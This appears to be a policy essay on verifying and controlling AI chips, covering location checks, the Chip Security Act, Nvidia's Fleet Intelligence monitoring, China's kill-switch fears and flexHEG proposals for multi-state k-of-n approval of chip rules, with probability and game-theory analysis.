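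If the server is in Singapore, a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out mainland China, because even the Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away. The chip could still be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. Servers in other cities can narrow this down, because the chip must be within range of all of them. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from a Georgetown University research centre that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. Some data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor are about that close to Singapore, so the check could not reliably show which country a chip there was in.

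An owner can delay a chip's answer but can't speed it up, so the chip can seem farther from the server than it is but never closer. To fool the server, a smuggler would have to copy the secret key out of the chip and answer from another device in Singapore while the chip worked in Shenzhen. This would be difficult, but a well-funded group might manage it.

Honest owners can also fail the check. Each extra millisecond of delay adds 150 km to the limit, and a broken undersea cable could send a data centre's traffic on a long detour. The server should repeat the measurement many times and keep the shortest time, and officials should not treat one failed check as evidence of smuggling.

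Each check shows which chip answered, roughly where it was and that it was switched on. It does not show what the chip was computing or for whom, so a Chinese company could rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet and the chip would still pass. But the records for every chip, like attestation reports, would together reveal how many chips a country had and when it opened a new data centre.

### The Chip Security Act

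Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group in the House introduced its own version. The bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. It also required officials to study further mechanisms, including ways to change how an illegally acquired chip works, possibly by slowing it down or disabling it. They had to prioritise confidentiality when developing any such requirements.

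In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version, reportedly by 42 votes to none. Its main provisions appear in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a critique by a blogger without legal training. Within a year of the law passing, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip sent to or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to let officials reliably verify, as far as practicable, whether the chip had been illegally diverted.

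Commerce would choose the mechanism after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments. It could be hardware, firmware, other software or periodic visits by inspectors. The techniques would have to be feasible when the law passed, so Commerce probably could not demand a newly designed chip. These provisions require a way to detect diversion. They neither require nor forbid a way to disable the chip, and they do not limit who may keep the location data or for how long.

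Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a dishonest operator could prepare for them. That is a fair point, since an operator with a week's notice might borrow servers to fill its empty racks. Rehman also thinks a year is too long, but Commerce could act sooner.

In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied to remove a different chip bill from the annual defence bill. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the next defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. One of the other two bills would ban, for at least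 18 months, sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and the other would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

As of 4 December, the negotiators had not released the final text, so the wording on location checks could still change. The defence bill is very likely to pass, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports all three chip bills, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

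### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and cosponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it.

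Foster wants the bill to pass, so he is not neutral, but Nvidia's product supports his account. Nvidia already sells chips that can sign reports about themselves, and it already estimates their location from signal delays. The association may still be right that the checks would not catch a determined smuggler, or that other companies' chips would be harder to adapt.

Newsroom America also reports that Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate, and the licence would be verified before the chip could connect. This would let officials stop a chip, whereas a location check only shows them that it may be in the wrong place. A certification authority has the same power over any device that needs its approval renewed.

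### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced the software that became Fleet Intelligence, describing it as "opt-in" and "customer-installed", a way for data centres to find faulty chips and save power. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software at "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and already monitors more than 100,000 of Nvidia's data centre chips.

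A small program on each server sends data to a service that Nvidia runs. According to Nvidia's technical description, this data includes power use, temperature, how busy each chip is, the state of its memory and network connections, errors and software versions. The program can read this information but can't change anything on the server. Nvidia has published the program's source code so that customers can see what it collects. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the service combines this data with signal delays to estimate where each chip is.

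The software also checks each chip's firmware, daily or on request. The chip signs measurements of its firmware with a key that traces back to Nvidia's root key. A second Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Only the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, support this attestation. American prosecutors' largest known smuggling case at the end of 2025 involved the older Hopper chips, which do not support it. Parameter values the chips in the smuggling operations that prosecutors uncovered at more than $160 million.

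Customers see their results on a dashboard that Nvidia hosts. They can use the software to prove the identity and location of their chips when the Commerce Department's export control bureau audits them. Nvidia has not said whether it will give the bureau data outside audits. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia has also not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

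The data on power and activity reveals more than the location does, and it isn't needed to stop smugglers. Thousands of linked chips running at full load for weeks are probably training a large AI model, while chips whose load rises in the morning and falls at night are more likely to be serving local users. Nvidia could learn a lot about its customers' businesses from this data, and an American court or agency might order it to share what it knows.

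### What refusal costs

Nvidia has not announced a penalty for refusing monitoring, but it can decline to sell to a company that refuses. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that Southeast Asian cloud providers had to join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. In late November, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026).

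The US government had just tightened its own rules. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that supplies a lot of computing power to companies in countries barred from buying them, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. They also need one to ship to those four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, which Commerce considers more likely to be smuggling routes. There is an exception for businesses headquartered in the United States, according to EconoTimes, and Nvidia's software requirement also exempts them.

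A small foreign cloud company therefore has little real choice. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, told Martin that the American server company, which has a base in Malaysia, would use Fleet Intelligence if that helped it get approval. He supported extra safeguards but feared that the rules could be "vilifying an entire region". His customers had already passed background checks and now faced another round.

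Those customers would also find it hard to appeal. American export control law exempts most of Commerce's decisions from ordinary court review, and Nvidia can generally choose its customers. Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because it invests in some cloud companies that compete with those it will monitor.

| Measure | What its operator learns | Can it stop an installed chip? |
|---|---|---|
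| Inspection | Which chips are on site that day | No |
| Location check | Which chip answered, roughly where and when | No |
| Fleet Intelligence | The same, plus how the chip is running and how busy it is | No |
| Operating licence, as Foster plans | At least which chips ask to connect | Yes, if somebody refuses the licence |

Nvidia can stop a foreign company from expanding by withholding new chips, even if it cannot turn off the ones the company already has. This would take effect more slowly than a kill switch, but it would still matter because AI companies replace their chips every few years. A company that lost its supply would at least have time to look for another.

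### China summons Nvidia

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 as a less powerful chip for the Chinese market, and the United States had just allowed sales to resume. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and American experts' claims that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was ready. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either capability.

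Nvidia denied it. The following week its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a built-in kill switch would endanger everyone, because hackers and hostile governments would try to take control of it. Nvidia's chips are in medical scanners, air traffic radar and traffic management systems as well as AI data centres. He compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

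He also cited the Clipper chip, which the NSA promoted from 1993. It encrypted phone calls but gave the US government a way to obtain the keys. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could block this access, because the chip protected the data that identified its key with only a 16-bit checksum. A user could try about 65,000 values to find a false one that passed. The design therefore weakened people's trust in the chip without reliably giving the government access.

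These are good arguments against a kill switch, particularly one controlled by a single key, but they are much less persuasive against location checks, which don't let anybody stop a chip. Reber accepted optional software that a customer controls, such as a phone's "find my phone" feature. Fleet Intelligence fitted that description when it was voluntary, but it no longer does for a foreign cloud company that has to run it to buy chips.

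Chinese officials can't settle the question by testing, because finding a hidden function in a chip with tens of billions of transistors is extremely difficult, and failing to find one proves little. Attestation doesn't help either. It shows only that the firmware is the version Nvidia expects, which would reassure a customer worried about hackers but not one worried about Nvidia or the US government.

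The strongest reason for concern is Nvidia's control of updates. Its data centre chips accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so the company could in principle write an update that slowed or disabled them, and the US government could try to order it to do so. The chips' owner would still have to install the update and could refuse, but would then miss security fixes. A chip whose updates needed approval from several countries, as in the flexHEG proposal, would give China better assurance than Nvidia's denials.

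### China's later measures

Chinese regulators soon began steering companies away from Nvidia. Vietnam Star reports that officials warned Nvidia against adding tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities". In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Reuters reported in November that the government had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

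China's fear of a kill switch is reasonable, but it also suits Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which gain customers whenever a regulator calls Nvidia's products unsafe. It is hard to tell how much each motive contributed to China's objections. China had already restricted the same trade itself when American lawmakers moved to put the chip bills into the defence bill. Beijing then called the chip bills a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

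Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although Faisal reports that it still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in its latest quarter. If customers in other countries come to share China's suspicions, they will buy chips that the United States can't supervise, and it will have less influence over AI hardware. Washington therefore has a practical reason to restrain itself, even if it doesn't care about foreigners' privacy.

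### Enforcement against surveillance

The argument for tracking starts from the fact that smugglers evade the present controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. The range is so wide because nobody checks where most chips end up. The center also found that the Commerce Department had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

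Supporters add that tracking is less restrictive than the alternatives. If Commerce can't tell honest companies in Malaysia from smugglers, it may restrict them all, as it did in November. An honest company that could prove where its chips were would have a better chance of getting more. An analyst quoted in Vietnam Star thought Fleet Intelligence could help companies in this way. But Commerce would have to make licences easier to get for companies with good records, which it has not promised to do.

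A system built to catch smugglers would also give the US government a map of other countries' AI industries, and critics worry that it could use the map in trade negotiations or to choose targets for spying. Hackers would want the map too. If the United States can demand this information from everyone who buys its chips, China can demand it from countries that buy Huawei's.

Both sides are partly right, because the checks can be useful while collecting much less data. To enforce the export rules, Commerce mostly needs to know whether a chip is in a country where it shouldn't be. A server could report only that a chip had passed and delete the exact times, keeping details only for chips that repeatedly failed. Independent organisations in the buyers' countries could run some of the servers, with American auditors checking that the clocks and locations were right. Officials in Washington would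 then learn less about honest owners and almost as much about smugglers. They would still need other evidence to catch a Chinese company renting chips abroad.

An owner whose chip stops responding should also have a chance to show it to an inspector before losing future supplies, because the chip may have been smuggled, but it may also be in a repair shop or behind a faulty router.

If a failed location check could shut down a chip, a broken cable could shut down a data centre. The House committee's wording may let Commerce choose a mechanism that could do this. Congress should rule this out in the final text, so that anyone who wants operating licences, as Foster does, has to win a separate vote for them.

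## A proposal for states to approve AI chip rules jointly

Nvidia's software and the American chip bills put one country in charge of checks on machines around the world. Three reports from April 2025, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describe how several states could share that control. They propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), which are security devices built around AI chips. The original idea came from the AI safety researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. The reports explain in far more detail than Tegmark and Omohundro did who would sign the rules and how the signers could misuse their position.

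### Chips that prove and chips that enforce

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing a small computer, called the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and everything outside it, where it could read the chip's data and instructions. A tamper-proof enclosure would surround both and erase their secret keys if anyone broke in.

Under a verification agreement, the guarantee processor only signs statements about what its chip has done. Suppose a company trains a model on thousands of chips. Each processor records how many operations its chip contributed, and together they can sign a statement that the total stayed below an agreed limit, without revealing the exact figure. The owner can still run any computation and refuse to provide any proof. Other governments would have to respond to a refusal by imposing sanctions, halting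 chip sales or ceasing to comply themselves.

Under a ruleset agreement, the processor blocks any computation that breaks the rules. For example, it might stop a large training run if the model failed a safety test. The ruleset serves as a specification, but the processor would usually check compliance using its own records instead of requiring a mathematical proof.

A binding commitment falls between the two. An owner locks its own chips to a rule for a fixed period and proves to others that it has done so. Two rivals could take turns locking a few chips at a time, so that neither would have to lock all of its chips before the other locked any.

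Verification agreements and ruleset agreements both need someone to sign updates. The signers have less power under a verification agreement, because installing updates can be voluntary. Each signed statement identifies the version that produced it, so a government can reject statements from outdated versions. Under a ruleset agreement, updates have to be mandatory because some owners would prefer to keep a looser rule, and the power to force updates gives the signers a way to stop the machines.

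### How a chip counts signatures

Petrie and Aarne (2025) give a short program for k-of-n approval in *Part II*, the technical volume of the series. The chip holds a list of n authorised parties and their public keys. It receives an update with a set of signatures.

1. The chip hashes the update and starts an empty list of valid signers.
2. It looks at the first signature, and skips it if the signer isn't authorised or has already counted.
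3. It uses the signer's public key to check the signature against the hash. If the signature is valid, the chip adds that signer to its list.
4. It repeats this for the remaining signatures and accepts the update as soon as k different parties have signed. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the update.

The program skips repeats, so one party can't supply all k signatures with a single key. But it can't detect whether one government controls two keys. It also doesn't check the update's age, so the chip needs a separate safeguard against reinstalling an old version that k parties once approved. Petrie and Aarne include that safeguard among the features they want in a guarantee processor.

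Different changes could need different numbers of signatures. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a number within a permitted range. An update could also change the threshold or the list of parties. As in The Update Framework, the k parties needed to approve such an update could expel everyone else, so changing the list should be hardest to approve.

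A party can prove that it signed an update by showing the signature. Proving that it never signed one is much harder, because the party would probably need evidence from every device that holds its key.

### Forging an update and blocking one

As with The Update Framework's root keys, an update needs signatures from k of the n parties. Forging an update therefore requires the keys of k parties, and n − k + 1 parties can block one by refusing to sign, because only k − 1 possible signers remain.

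Take the earlier example of five keyholders, each with a 5% chance of losing its key to a thief in a given year, and suppose that each also has a 10% chance of refusing a particular update. If all these events are independent, the chance of a forgery under a 3-of-5 rule is the chance that thieves get three, four or five keys:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

The same method gives the other figures.

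| Rule | Keys needed to forge | Chance of forgery | Refusals needed to block | Chance of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 22.6% | 5 | 0.001% |
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 2.3% | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 0.12% | 3 | 0.86% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 0.003% | 2 | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 0.00003% | 1 | 41% |

On these assumptions, requiring three of the five signatures looks like a good compromise. Requiring all five would make forgery almost impossible, but two in every five updates would be blocked by at least one signer.

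However, the keys probably would not be compromised independently. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that a flaw in a shared signature algorithm or a common type of signing hardware exposes every key at once. The chance of forgery then rises to about 1.1% under 3-of-5 and 1% under 5-of-5. Requiring all five signatures would give almost no extra protection against forgery, but it would still have a 41% chance of blocking an update. The parties could reduce the risk of a shared flaw by using different equipment and algorithms. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) recommends a similar mixture for the circuits that check licences on a chip.

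Refusals aren't independent either, because allies often act together. If two of the five parties always vote the same way, the chance of blocking under 3-of-5 rises from 0.86% to 2.8%. Giving one state several votes, each with its own representative, wouldn't make those votes independent, since the state would have a reason to make its representatives vote together. The chance of refusal also depends on what the update does, so the same 10% can't apply to both a routine repair and a rule that would slow down one country's AI industry.

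### Unanimous approval and a three-month life

In *Part III*, the volume on international security, Aarne and Petrie (2025) begin with a simple design for a ruleset agreement. A few major states or groups of states act as approvers, and the manufacturer puts their public keys into each device during assembly. Every approver must sign a new ruleset. Each update has a limited lifetime, such as three months, after which the device locks down unless it has received a new version. A smaller group of approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current version's lifetime.

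Suppose the approvers are the United States, China and a European bloc, and version 8 of the rules expires on 31 March. One of them refuses to sign version 9. Without an extension, every device fails closed on 1 April. If a majority can approve extensions, the other two can extend version 8 until the end of June while negotiations continue. The objecting approver can then block version 9 without shutting down every device.

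The lifetime makes owners install new rules. Without it, one state could quietly keep the old version on its chips until its rivals had installed a stricter one. With a three-month lifetime, it could still delay for up to three months. Aarne and Petrie suggest starting with about one month, while engineers are still finding bugs, and lengthening the period later. A shorter lifetime brings new rules into force sooner but gives the approvers less time to settle a dispute.

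### Hostage-taking and secret extensions

If every approver had to sign an extension, any one of them could demand concessions by threatening to let all the chips stop. The threat would be worst from a state that had secretly bypassed the controls on its own chips, because it could disable its rivals' chips by refusing to sign and lose nothing itself.

Letting a single approver sign extensions removes that threat but makes cheating possible. Suppose all the approvers sign a strict version 9 after learning of a new danger. One of them could then secretly extend version 8 and keep using it in some of its data centres. The chips there would have a valid signature and could not detect that version 9 exists.

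The overlap rule for log witnesses also shows how many states would have to cheat to approve conflicting updates. If k of the n parties sign each of two conflicting updates, at least 2k − n parties must have signed both. Under a 2-of-4 rule that minimum is zero, so two rival pairs could each approve their own ruleset. Under a 3-of-5 rule at least one party would have to sign both, which an honest party would refuse to do. The minimum overlap must be larger than f to protect against f dishonest parties, so a 5-of-7 rule, with an overlap of three, tolerates two.

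In Aarne and Petrie's design, all n approvers sign the update and a smaller number, e, sign the extension, so everyone who signs a secret extension has also agreed to the new rules. A secret extension therefore takes e dishonest states, while forcing a shutdown takes n − e + 1. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so making one kind of abuse harder makes the other easier. Under majority rule, each kind takes three states if there are five approvers but only two if there are three, in which case two of the blocs could threaten the third.

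Aarne and Petrie also suggest having chips attest to the version they are running. A government could get around this by claiming that some chips had been lost in transit and running them in a secret data centre. They also propose keeping each approver's key inside a tamper-proof device that numbers everything it signs, so that the approver couldn't secretly sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

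A public log might be simpler. Chips could reject any extension that lacked an inclusion proof from the log and signatures from witnesses in rival states. Every extension would then be visible, but enough approvers could still openly extend an old version.

### Vetoes and votes

Unanimity protects each approver against rules aimed at its own industry. It also lets the least cautious approver set the level of safety, because no new restriction passes until that state agrees. A larger group of approvers makes abuse harder, but it probably slows every decision and includes a less cautious state than a smaller group would.

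Aarne and Petrie consider replacing the veto with a majority or supermajority vote, in which larger states might have more votes. They expect major states to resist, since the others could combine to pass a rule that slowed a type of chip or AI model used mainly in one country. They write that if a rule needs k of n votes to pass, a state needs at least n − k votes to block it alone, but the correct number is n − k + 1. For example, if a rule needs 10 of 15 votes, a state needs six to block it, because if it had only five, the other ten would be enough to pass the rule.

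A state that doesn't know whether it will lead or lag in AI might still prefer voting. It would give up its own veto in return for a way to restrain whichever country got ahead.

One could also accept the veto over extensions and let any approver stop the machines. AI development would then continue only with the consent of every major power, which some people would consider reasonable for a technology that could endanger everyone. This would be much easier to defend if the veto covered only chips for research and development, while chips that hospitals or power companies relied on could keep running existing models.

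### What smaller states would get

A small group of powerful approvers leaves most countries out. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one approver's place and act as a bloc. The bloc would have a veto but would need its own rules for using it. If 40 states shared a key, failing to agree by the deadline would have the same effect as refusing, and a powerful neighbour might need to pressure only a few of them.

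The countries outside the group would often be those with the least computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that 30 of those countries offer the chips used for AI. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access to downloadable AI models would make poorer countries more dependent on foreign companies. He would combine access to those models with safeguards on chips, under an international body that does some of what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material.

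That would give smaller states a reason to join, because they would get technology as well as a share of a vote. They would still depend on chips from other countries and on approvers whose interests might differ from theirs. They might benefit more from having their own inspectors in the factories than from a one-fortieth share of a veto.

### Limits on future rules

A baseline ruleset would limit the damage from a deadlock or a hostile majority. When its approval expired, a chip would fall back to a restricted set of uses that nobody could revoke. Petrie and colleagues suggest allowing any computation on a small group of chips with a slow connection to the outside world. The baseline could also always allow certain tasks, such as running a model that authorities had approved as safe.

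With a generous baseline, the approvers might not need lifetime extensions, because a failed negotiation would no longer stop ordinary work. States might also accept majority voting more readily. But a country limited to the baseline couldn't develop advanced AI, so the major powers would probably still want a veto.

If the baseline had a security flaw, nobody could force owners to install a repair, and an attacker could let a chip's approval expire on purpose and then exploit the flaw. A permanently approved model might also turn out to be more dangerous than its testers thought. If single governments could grant permanent approvals, each could exempt its own models from the common rules. The baseline's level is also hard to choose, since a high one would permit dangerous work and a very low one would hardly protect anybody.

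Dalrymple's original idea limited what future rules could require. For instance, no update could ever have made a chip report its location or activity to a government. Like Tegmark and Omohundro's meta-contracts, these limits need a permanent bottom layer that somebody has written correctly in advance. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely enough for a chip to detect one. A rule against disadvantaging particular countries would be even harder to write, because a neutrally worded limit on one type of chip could still affect mainly one country. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could do any of this. Fixing a permitted range for a few numbers would be more realistic.

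A ratchet is a simpler restriction, under which rules can only become looser. The approvers could achieve this by never forcing an update, since owners would install only the versions that gave them more freedom. Nobody would have to fear a harsher rule later. But the approvers couldn't respond to a new danger or make owners install a security fix, and if they loosened a rule by mistake, they couldn't tighten it again.

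Aarne and Petrie can imagine a ratchet working after a serious AI incident. The first chips would block all large computations, and later updates would allow specific kinds as researchers showed they were safe. But better algorithms could eventually make even the smaller, permitted computations dangerous, and a ratchet would leave no way to lower the limit.

### Would states keep to the agreement?

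Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival powers to ask when cheating would pay. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1. Three other quantities matter:

- U(W) is the value of winning an AI race, compared with cooperation.
- P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both sides.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the first side to break the agreement wins the race, if there is no catastrophe.

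Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as zero. A state that breaks the agreement gains U(W) only if it avoids catastrophe and then wins, so cooperation is stable when

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 and that the risk of catastrophe is at least 10%. At those limits, neither side should break the agreement unless its chance of winning is at least about 74%, since 1/(1.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.74.

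Because P(W|D) can't exceed 1, cooperation is stable whatever the odds of winning when U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) is less than 1, or P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W). The paper mistakenly gives the condition as P(doom) > 1/U(W), which is equivalent only when U(W) is 2. If winning is worth 4, its threshold is 25% when it should be 75%, which makes an unstable agreement look safe.

The table gives the chance of winning above which breaking the agreement pays.

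| Value of winning | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 30% risk | Breaking never pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% | 33% risk |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% | 50% risk |
| 4 | 26% | 28% | 36% | 75% risk |

The result depends heavily on how much governments want to win. If the value of winning, U(W), is 4 and the risk is 30% or less, a government does better by breaking the agreement, even when the other side notices at once and the race is even. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that U(W) could be between 2 and 10 if states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to the amount gained. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between that view and the view that states care little about further gains.

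They based the 10% risk partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They raised the figure because a race without coordination should be more dangerous. But the model depends on what governments believe the risk is, and a leader who dismisses it will be more tempted to cheat.

The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If losing to another country were worth 0.3 instead of zero, the 74% threshold would fall to about 68%. A country that is already far ahead might not join. With an 80% chance of winning and a U(W) of 1.5, it should join an equal agreement only if it puts the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. Its rival could offer concessions to make cooperation worth more to the leading country.

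### Why the authors prefer verification

Aarne and Petrie think verification would probably be more stable than a ruleset agreement, provided that it could control the relevant risks. A ruleset seems harder to break because the chips enforce it, but a state that has secretly learned to bypass the controls could exceed the limits while its rival's chips are still restricted. It could then refuse to sign the update that would release them. If one side cheats under verification, the other can abandon the limits as soon as it finds out, so the cheater gains only a short lead.

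Rules are also hard to write. The same computation can find a flaw in a computer system for someone who wants to fix it or someone who wants to exploit it, and the chip can't distinguish the two cases. A ruleset that governments couldn't change alone might also seem to violate their sovereignty. Petrie and colleagues conclude that early chips would probably do best with verification, and perhaps binding commitments, but no forced updates.

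Verification has serious weaknesses of its own. A government can move chips to a secret site and claim it lost them, and a terrorist group won't care about sanctions. If the agreement collapsed, every country would still have unrestricted chips and could start racing immediately. In the model, this danger makes cheating less attractive because it raises P(doom), but that would be little help if somebody cheated anyway.

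A ruleset could be the better choice if breaking the rules for a few hours were enough to gain a decisive advantage, because detection would come too late. Aarne and Petrie didn't find that plausible in April 2025. Governments would need to keep reviewing that judgment as AI systems improved.

### Safeguards against abuse

The same hardware could help governments control what people compute for political reasons. Aarne and Petrie would limit any agreement to real threats to international security and have countries write protections into national laws or constitutions. Enforcement would apply only to specialised AI chips, not to phones or other personal devices. With verification, owners would always know what they were proving and could refuse an unlawful demand. A baseline ruleset would protect some uses even if all the approvers agreed to restrict them.

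The freedom to refuse may have little practical value. A small cloud company can already decline Nvidia's monitoring software, but it may then be unable to buy more chips.

For chips that need an operating licence, Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence from any one of several major states. No single government could then switch off a rival's machines, because all the others would have to refuse a licence too. But under this 1-of-n rule, a thief in the earlier five-party example has a 22.6% chance of getting at least one key that could keep a dangerous machine running. A friendly government could also issue the licence. The suggestion suits machines whose shutdown would do more harm than their misuse, which may not be true of advanced AI chips.

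The proposal's last argument is that governments convinced that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons will impose some kind of control anyway, and that joint control would be more private and transparent. Such governments probably would tend to impose control, but that doesn't justify any particular list of approvers. The first governments to agree on a list would have a strong reason to keep it short.

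### Critics and later proposals

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. He puts joint cryptographic approval of training runs in the lowest category, "speculative", because nobody has built a prototype. It isn't clear who would choose the signatories, how they would manage their keys or what would happen if one didn't respond. Aarne and Petrie's extensions partly address the last question for existing rules, but they don't help a company that is waiting for permission to start a new training run.

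Ansari also argues that better engineering alone can't remove the political objections. The IAEA works with the consent of its members and can't switch off their reactors, so a body that could disable chips would have much more power than the IAEA, to which it is usually compared. Sharing the power among several states would help, but he notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

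Time is another difficulty. Petrie and Aarne wanted the devices ready for large data centres by 2027. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls and another four years to deploy them widely. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips. The flexHEG paper acknowledges that any of them could leave the agreement by producing chips without the controls.

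Some later proposals rely more on enforcement than the flexHEG proposal recommends. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for a worldwide "pause button" that would prevent training runs above a set size. Chips would enforce limits on computation and need licences to operate, and governments would track chips and control their production. An expert panel would review the limit regularly, and regulators would have the power to change it quickly. Quick changes would be hard to combine with a rule that every major power must sign each one.

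In September 2025 Petrie proposed putting thousands of small off-switches inside each AI chip. Every switch would need a recent licence before it let its part of the chip work. An attacker would have to defeat most of the switches without damaging the chip, and 10,000 of them would take up only about 0.5% of a large chip. Petrie recommends that several parties hold the licensing keys jointly, but does not say who they should be. He also recommends that they store backups in different places and use different keys for different batches of chips.

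The main version of this design builds the public keys permanently into the circuits. This protects against somebody quietly replacing them, but it also means that, unlike in the flexHEG design, an update can't change the list of signers. If the chip held a separate key for each state, a government that joined the agreement later could never become a signer for chips already sold, and the other governments could never remove a signer that had betrayed them.
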